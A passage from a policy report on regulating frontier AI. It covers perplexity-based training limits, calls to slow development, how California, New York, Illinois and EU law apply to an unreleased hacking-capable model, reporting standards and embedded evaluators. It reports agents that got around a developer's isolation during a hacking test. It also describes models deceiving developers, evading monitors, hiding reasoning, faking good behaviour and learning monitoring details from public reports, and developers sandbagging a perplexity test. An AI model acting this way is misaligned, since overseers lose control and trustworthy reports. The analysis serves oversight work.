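Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers cut text into tokens in different ways and shorter tokens are easier to predict individually. Suppose company A's model has an average error of 0.80 per token, and its tokens average 4.0 bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English text). Company B's model has an average error of 0.60 per token, and its tokens average 2.8 bytes. A's model is the better predictor, because its error per byte is 0.200 and B's is 0.214. But a limit that stopped any model with an error below 0.70 per token would stop B's model and let A's continue.

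This problem has come up in practice. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since measuring per byte removes the difference. But Davidmanheim's complaint is about fairness, and is that a company that sincerely wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting.

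Results measured per byte still depend on the test text. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code. A company that trained its model on less code would get worse results on this test without necessarily having a less capable model, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have OpenAI's code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but agrees it is possible, partly because OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

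The scale may also be misleading near the bottom. Some text is impossible to predict, so the lowest achievable score is above 0, but nobody knows by how much. If that minimum were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove 5% of its avoidable error, while one that improved from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. Progress could then appear to slow on the graph even as the models made larger improvements.

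A developer under such a limit might also cheat by making its model look worse than it is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise the measured error while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate, though he accepts that sabotaging one dataset would be trivial. An auditor could make cheating harder by choosing the test text after the developer hands over the model.

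Stein-Perlman also objects to limiting models by capability, because researchers could keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit. Capabilities could then jump when someone lifted the limit or a rival stole the methods. He would rather cap computing power, which would restrict experiments as well as large runs. But a fixed cap permits more capable models as training methods become more efficient, and one METR employee preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. A regime that used both measures would cover more, but it would also require more measurement and create more to argue about.

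The measure is already useful to an investigator looking at a single company. OpenAI's graph includes an unreleased model that is some way ahead of GPT-6.2, which outsiders could otherwise have learned only from a leak or an announcement. If every model were scored on the same text and tokens, a dated series of scores would show when each improvement arrived and whether pretraining continued during a supposed pause.

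### Calls to slow down, and the replies

The July 2026 statement on pacing by staff at frontier companies showed that some insiders, as well as outside critics, supported slowing down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. He has since proposed legislation based on this argument. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals, several of which would apply before a model is released. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and could not pass certain capability thresholds without meeting safety standards. He also wants embedded evaluators with access similar to employees'.

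The most specific limit Dario Amodei has proposed is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build its successor. In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that he wants researchers to use the time for safety tests and better security.

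Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model and can't start the next without help from the last. It would produce about three models a year. A 60-day wait after each model would reduce that to two, and a 90-day wait to about 1.7. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On the same assumptions, that would reduce the number to about 2.7. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

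A wait of this kind restricts the use of a model in AI research but leaves the company free to sell it. That would partly answer the objection in *Beware delaying public deployment*, since the public might get a model before the company used it to build the next one. It would do little to prevent theft, because the weights would exist during the wait. The wait would also need a clear start date. InfoCom says that Anthropic's trial will count from the end of training, but a company could claim that training ended earlier than it did, or delay the end with one more small training run.

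Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants slower development at home and tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He has critics on both sides. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. According to InfoCom, President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

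OpenAI published its call for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's second essay, so the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic now say in public that development needs limits. Amodei has asked for legislation, while Altman and Brockman have asked for shared industry standards. Altman has tied the use of perplexity to the White House Accord, under which, he says, the companies agreed to establish safety standards. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

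The closest thing to a joint institution is a standards body that has yet to be set up. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to establish it by early 2027 under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. To set a limit on training, its members would have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but according to Mowshowitz, by the end of November it had neither published its perplexity scores nor named a specific alternative.

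## Applying current law to an unreleased model

Most of the limits developers set for themselves are voluntary, but some laws now apply to a model before its release, or even if it is never released. This section applies those laws to a hypothetical developer with annual revenue above $500 million and offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin. In January 2027 it trains a model in California with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 February its tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them unaided. Staff in all four offices use the model for the next 181 days, until 31 July, mostly to write code and run experiments. The developer then stores the weights and never releases them.

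None of the laws below outright forbids developing an unreleased model with dangerous capabilities. They mainly require the developer to write policies, follow them and report to a government office. The American requirements come from the laws of three states.

| Event in 2027 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training or use begins | Published framework | Published framework and a disclosure statement | Disclosure statement; framework only from 2028 |
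| Tests reveal the hacking ability | No report | No report | No report |
| Internal use, February to July | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule | Much the same as New York |
| A critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| What the public can see | The framework | The framework and the developer's name | The developer's name; audit reports from 2028 |
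| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a version of an existing frontier model trained further for hacking also counts. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

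The developer therefore needs a published framework before it has a finished model. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

The company writes its own framework but must then follow it. Giving ordinary staff access to a model with this hacking ability is a violation if the framework bars it, but not if the framework says only that the company may consider restrictions. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague. The company can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so staff could be using the model under the new rules for four weeks before the public saw them.

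A developer must produce a longer report on each model, with summaries of its risk assessments, only when it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, other than one whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The hypothetical developer never has to produce this report, even if it hires METR to test the model. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, used Mythos Preview to secure their own software, which looks like deployment under this definition, although the public had no access.

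The definition of catastrophic risk also matters. The California Legislature covered risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, if the risk is foreseeable and material and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways. With biological weapons, expert-level help is enough. With hacking, the model must carry out the attack itself, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". (Evading the control of its developer or user also counts.)

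An attack that a spy directed step by step using stolen weights might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. The hypothetical model works unaided, so an attack by it could qualify, but the developer could argue that its staff supervise every session and that the risk is not material. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so California might be unable to regulate work for an intelligence agency.

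Once internal use begins, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use. By default, summaries are due every three months, so Cal OES would receive about two covering the 181 days. But the developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. On a yearly schedule, the first summary could arrive after staff had stopped using the model, although the state could dispute that a year was reasonable.

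The word "any" is another weakness, because the developer must summarise only the assessments it makes, and its duty to make one comes mainly from the framework it wrote for itself. SB 53 also doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so the developer could leave out test scores and the number of staff with access. Delaney and colleagues' proposed reporting standard tries to fill this gap.

Under California law, discovering the hacking ability is not a reportable incident. Theft of the weights or loss of control of the model is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an intruder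 copied the hypothetical model's weights in May and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would probably not have to file an incident report.

The incidents of 2026 show how narrow this is. OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal caused no known injury and far less than $1 billion of known damage, so it probably would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to qualifying because the agents got around OpenAI's isolation during a test of hacking, not of deception. But a lawyer could still dispute whether they had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI.

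The rule on false statements poses a greater legal risk to a developer with a secret model. SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially misleading statements about how much catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If the chief executive told a journalist in April that none of the company's models could carry out a serious cyberattack, the attorney general might have a case, so refusing to comment would be legally safer.

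Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know their contents, and the summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The information most relevant to the hypothetical model may therefore stay within Cal OES.

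### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's definitions and duties and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The law covers the hypothetical model because staff in the New York office run it, although the developer trained it elsewhere. Blocking access from New York might be enough to avoid the law.

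Before those staff start work with the model, the developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the office publishes the names of companies that have filed. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, or $181,000 plus fees for the whole period of use. That is a trivial sum for a frontier developer, but it would be hard for a company as well known as OpenAI or Anthropic to operate unregistered without being noticed.

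The New York office has more power over internal use than Cal OES. A developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. The office also decides what else a disclosure statement must contain, and it can adopt rules that require further reports. It could probably use these powers to demand a list of internal models without a new law. The New York State Senate text also allows the office to share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, though the summaries remain exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

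New York's 72-hour limit for incident reports starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation before reporting. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to a theft that falls outside that definition.

### Illinois

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need to publish a framework under it until 2028. Disclosure statements begin in 2027. On a literal reading, so do summaries of internal-use assessments, because lawmakers set no later date for them. A developer might object that it can't report under a framework it isn't yet required to have, but this objection would be weak for a company that already has one under California law.

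Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audit requirement also doesn't take effect until 1 January 2028. From then on, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these the first independent safety audits of frontier models required by any state.

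That description is generous, because the auditor checks only whether the company substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, and doesn't have to test any model. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report. Still, the audit covers the rule on internal-use summaries, and the auditor can see unredacted versions of all the material reasonably necessary for the job. Someone outside the company could at last compare a summary with the test results behind it.

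The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict what they write down. It has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. Even Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, but it is unclear how this applies to a model it never deploys.

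In the hypothetical case, internal use ends five months before the audit requirement begins. Unless the developer voluntarily gave an outsider access earlier, outsiders would see the record only through a regulator's inquiry or a lawsuit.

Fines are unlikely to deter a determined developer in any of the three states. If a developer failed to file both summaries that were due, and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalties would be $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it earned the combined $10 million in less than three hours. A public finding that a company had hidden a dangerous model would probably hurt it much more than the fines.

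### What employees can report

Suppose that in May an engineer in San Francisco who uses the model to write code sees it probing the company's network. SB 53's special protection probably doesn't cover the engineer, because it applies only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as safety testers.

The tester may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company need not have broken any law. If it punishes her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report.

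The engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but keeping and using a dangerous model is not illegal in itself. The engineer might have a strong case if the company had filed no risk summaries, but the summaries are confidential, so an ordinary employee would not know whether the company had filed any.

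An engineer in Chicago would have more protection. Illinois has a similar special rule for safety staff, but its general Whistleblower Act also protects any employee who, in good faith, tells a government agency about a practice that poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 also protects employees who disclose violations of the AI law, without specifying whom they must tell. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. None of the three AI laws protects an employee who tells a reporter about a dangerous but legal use of a model, which may be one reason so many accounts of internal models come from unnamed people.

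California and Illinois also require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The company must give monthly updates to whoever raised a concern, and at least once a quarter it must share the concern and the company's response with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A board member can ask for these reports to learn about the hypothetical model. If the channel works, the board should have seen the tester's May warning by the end of August.

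### How OpenAI reads its duty

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI applies its risk processes to models it offers outside the company. For internal use, it applies them only "in some cases", and only to the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI doesn't explain which cases.

California's wording is broader. The state requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so other risks count as well. On OpenAI's reading, staff might assess whether the hypothetical model would evade its monitors without assessing what a malicious employee could do with it. The framework does have separate security measures against theft and insider threats. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them, screens employees and contractors,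 and monitors for unusual activity. These measures could make misuse less likely, but they don't assess how much harm it could do.

OpenAI's use of two documents may matter even more. Its pledge to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, parts of which OpenAI regards as going beyond its legal duties. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own "frontier AI framework", which most naturally means the document the company designates as such. So if OpenAI broke its pledge to halt, the attorney general might have to argue that the pledge had been a misleading statement, which would be harder to prove.

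The designated framework does contain some commitments that a regulator could check. For example, OpenAI's listed security measures include sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", which normally limit a model's outgoing connections. In September, a configuration error let a model in training contact another company's chatbot. This doesn't prove a violation, because a control can fail even when a company has applied it. But California could reasonably ask for the configuration records.

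### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations knows before training starts that the model will cross it. If the duty to notify applies, the Commission should hear about the hypothetical model before anyone finds that it can hack.

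Whether the duty applies is less clear, because the Act's rules for models depend on "placing on the market". Its rules for AI systems, which combine a model with tools and an interface, also cover "putting into service", including for the developer's own use. Under recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use usually involves connecting a model to tools and company infrastructure, so Kwon and Casper conclude from this recital that the Act would cover most internal models in operational use.

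But an exception in the same recital weakens their conclusion. The duties should not apply if a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. If the hypothetical model writes code for a product on sale, its work may be essential to that product. Experiments for a future model are harder to classify. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but can't create duties by themselves, so a court may have to settle this. The developer's Dublin office also matters, because the argument that the model was in service in the EU would be much weaker if only staff in the United States used it.

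The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or goes into service. It also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model organism for safety research would qualify, but not a system that speeds up commercial AI development. On that reading, the developer's early tests are exempt, but the daily use that follows isn't.

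Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Those incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Code, unlike the state laws, might cover a theft of weights that has not injured anyone.

However, a signatory must give the Commission a detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect European regulators to see little more than a high-level policy document for an internal model. This expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should also require a Model Report.

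The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce the risk. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. That gives a large developer a strong reason to find out whether the rules cover its unreleased model under recital 97.

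### Federal proposals and promises

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. It covers systems developed "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a system that automates a company's own research.

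The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, where deploying means letting the system out of the developer's custody. The hypothetical developer doesn't plan to do that, so the ban doesn't affect it. It might well be breaking its duty to take part in the programme, but the department would have to learn about the model from an employee or an accident.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

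An auditor with full access might discover the hypothetical model, but the accord is voluntary, so a court could not punish a company for breaching it by keeping the auditor away from the model. If the company then claimed publicly that the auditor had examined all its models, it could be liable under the state rules on misleading statements.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The agency may be able to obtain internal documents that no state has seen. But it could have difficulty basing a consumer case on a model that no consumer can use, unless the company had misled the public about it.

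### Where the hypothetical developer escapes

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into unclear scope, one-off assessments and regulators' lack of information. The hypothetical developer can benefit from all three without lying.

Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope in the state laws is the word "extensively", which California and New York don't define and Illinois has since copied. The developer could decide that 50 researchers using the model every day is not extensive use, and postpone the safeguards review that its framework promises. But the ambiguity is less damaging than they suggest, because the word applies only to that review. The duty to send summaries covers any internal use, so the developer can't avoid it by keeping the number of users small.

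One-off assessments are a bigger problem. Suppose the developer assesses the model on 1 February, lets it launch training runs in March and fine-tunes it on the company's own code in April. A summary sent on 1 May could describe the February assessment accurately but give a misleading picture of the model now in use. The state laws let each company decide which changes are material. The EU's Code is better here because access to new tools can count as a reason to reassess, but the provider still judges whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument. For its most capable models under the Act, OpenAI plans to consider every six months whether its report needs an update, but the model in this example is in use for only six months in total.

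Regulators' lack of information is the most serious weakness, because an official who doesn't know about the model can't question how the company classified it. Kwon and Casper compared the laws in a table in January 2026, and several of its entries now need a correction or qualification.

| Entry in January 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California and New York require quarterly summaries | Quarterly is the default; a developer can set another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the regulator's agreement in New York |
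| New York's register identifies developers but not their internal models | Still true of the listed contents, but the new office can require more |
| The state laws have no independent check on what companies report | Still true in California and New York; Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 |
| The EU requires detailed reports only for models on the market | Still the case, but the Commission can now demand information and impose fines |
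| The federal bill can't be enforced against purely internal models | The bill is still only a proposal |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are obeying the duties already in force. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries but gives no list or count of filings, so outsiders can't use it to distinguish a company that has filed every three months since the law took effect from one that has filed nothing. California also has no register of the developers that owe summaries, so officials have to work out for themselves whose summaries are missing.

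Enforcement would be easier to see, because the attorney general must bring a civil action to collect a penalty under SB 53. But a lack of lawsuits would be poor evidence of compliance while officials have only the companies' own summaries.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on critical safety incidents, using anonymised and combined figures. New York's annual reports start in 2028, and the first from Illinois is due by 1 January 2029. None of these reports is legally required to cover the internal-use summaries. If the hypothetical developer has no reportable incident during its 181 days, its model need not appear in any of them.

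## Writing evaluation and disclosure rules for unreleased models

The developer in the legal example could use a dangerous model for six months, comply with three state laws and still tell regulators very little about it. A better rule has to specify when the duty to report begins, what the developer must test, what the report must contain, and who receives and checks it.

### When the duty begins

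Computing power is the simplest trigger for these rules, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, and will miss a growing number of capable models as training becomes more efficient. Its best use is probably to give the regulator early notice of a large run.

A trigger based on test results is much closer to the danger. But if only a bad result creates a duty, a developer can avoid it by not testing, so the rule must also require testing. People may also disagree about the result. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)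 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. If a duty began only when the developer declared a threshold crossed, Anthropic would have had no duty in the meantime. It is safer to start the duty when the developer can no longer rule out a crossing, the standard OpenAI applied to Astra in August.

Starting the duty with internal use would cover models whose dangers the tests had missed, but the drafter has to define "use" precisely. It could mean the first time anyone outside the training and testing teams runs the model, or an automated system runs it for ordinary work. Someone could still steal the model before then, so security duties would have to begin during training.

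Material change is the hardest trigger to define. The most detailed attempt is the standard for internal-use risk reports by Delaney and colleagues, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in April 2026. The standard covers any internal system that poses a higher risk than every system the developer has released. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out, such as training that leads it to reason in strings of numbers instead of words.

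The developer of a system in scope must update its report within 14 days if the earlier argument for safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious and unforeseen incident. Adding one tool or editing the model's standing instructions doesn't by itself require an update. Quarterly reports cover these smaller changes, because many of them together can make a system much riskier.

Fourteen days is a long time to wait for a full report if staff are already using the model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which Delaney and colleagues cite, describes a 24-hour review before internal deployment. A rule could therefore require a short notice with the first results before anyone starts ordinary work with the model, and the full report two weeks later.

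### Testing with safeguards off and on

The rule also has to specify which version of the model the developer tests. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both before and after they add safeguards. The first set shows what someone could do with the model after getting around the safeguards, and the second shows whether the model refuses dangerous requests, including when a user tries to trick it.

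FAR.AI illustrated this with four models that are now old. It gave them weapons-related chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
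| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Neither knowledge scores nor refusals alone are enough to judge how dangerous a model is. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Judged only by its refusals, o1 might seem as harmless as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a thief who removed the safeguards would get a more knowledgeable model. FAR.AI calls this work a proof of concept, not a safety evaluation. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions harmless enough for the models to answer. FAR.AI wants government security institutes to have access to those versions, under strict security.

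Developers may not add some safeguards to a model until launch. The "safeguards on" result for an unreleased model should therefore come from the version staff use, not from a planned public version. If staff use several versions, the one with the fewest restrictions matters most.

A statute that names particular tests will soon be out of date. Even current tests may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse when several AI agents work together, as they often do inside a frontier developer. A better statute would let the regulator update a list of tests and would require developers to file their testing plans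 before they see any results.

### What the report contains

Delaney and colleagues organise the report around two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses, steals or tampers with one. For each threat, the developer has to discuss means, motive and opportunity. The table lists some of the evidence Delaney and colleagues ask for.

| | Model acting on its own | Malicious insider |
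|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on hard benchmarks; share of the company's own software tasks the model can do; ability to hide its reasoning | How much the model adds to public ones in biology, chemistry and hacking; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cheating in training; misbehaviour during real use | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged as a concern |
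| Opportunity | What the model can change or run; how well monitors catch planted attacks; results of attempts to defeat the controls | Number of people with each level of access; logging; approvals for sensitive operations |

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the means to do harm weakens as models become more capable. The argument that it lacks the opportunity holds only while the developer's controls work, so the developer has to keep testing them with attacks. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide access could do harm if it chose to. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a model can fake good behaviour.

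Some of the more useful entries are spending and computing figures rather than test scores. The standard suggests reporting how much the company spends on running models for AI research compared with what it pays its researchers, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. A regulator could check these figures against payroll and computing bills, which are harder to manipulate than a benchmark.

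The developer must also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and say how uncertain it is. A technical annex gives the prompts, tools and scoring rules for each test so others can repeat it.

The standard has two weaknesses that a drafter should fix. It does not cover thieves who have no help from inside the developer, although they would gain more from an internal model than from a weaker public one. It also lets a developer argue that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems already available to the public, so a rival's reckless release would make the developer's own model easier to justify. A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, would prevent this second problem.

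Developers will object to the burden of reporting, but the standard limits it by letting them report mainly on their riskiest model, reuse recent studies that are still valid, and file a short quarterly update if little has changed. A company that has honestly assessed whether a model is safe to use should already have most of the material for the first report. A company that hasn't will have to pay for the testing as well as the paperwork, which is part of the rule's purpose. The burden on smaller companies is a fairer concern, which a revenue threshold like those in the state laws can address.

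### Who gets to read it

Delaney and colleagues give regulators a report that is as complete as reasonably possible, and the public a summary with redactions for safety and intellectual property. The section on insiders goes only to regulators, in a separate annex, because describing how the company vets and watches its staff would help a malicious employee avoid detection. The public summary also needs care because a misbehaving model might read it and learn how the company monitors it.

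This largely answers the objection that disclosure helps attackers, if the regulator can keep the information secret. A government office holding every frontier developer's security plans would be an attractive target, as would an outside evaluator. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions.

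Trade secrets are harder to deal with because they are often the best evidence. Anthropic redacted METR's November report partly because the details were commercially sensitive, as McCandlish acknowledged in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to keep training methods from the public, but not from a regulator. It also doesn't justify hiding the test scores, the dates or the decision to keep using a model, none of which would teach a competitor how to build one. A high score might still spur rivals by showing them what is possible. If that is a serious worry, the regulator could receive the score at once and publish it months later.

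### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

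A week later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly but can't reveal the redacted material.

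Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. The limit on architecture could matter for safety, because METR may have to take Anthropic's word on whether a new design still reasons in readable text.

METR has by far the best terms of any of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, conducts a narrower review and needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier, in which evaluators would get more information than SecureBio does and could publish without approval. METR's redacted November report came from a separate project that began earlier, so it is not evidence of how the new terms work.

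OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors, including during internal use.
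- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitors as well.
- Transluce, a research group, has six weeks on site to examine how well the company's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to oversight.

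OpenAI has kept more control over Apollo than Anthropic kept over METR. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, and it can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unflattering.

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that these terms fall short of the access Altman had promised.

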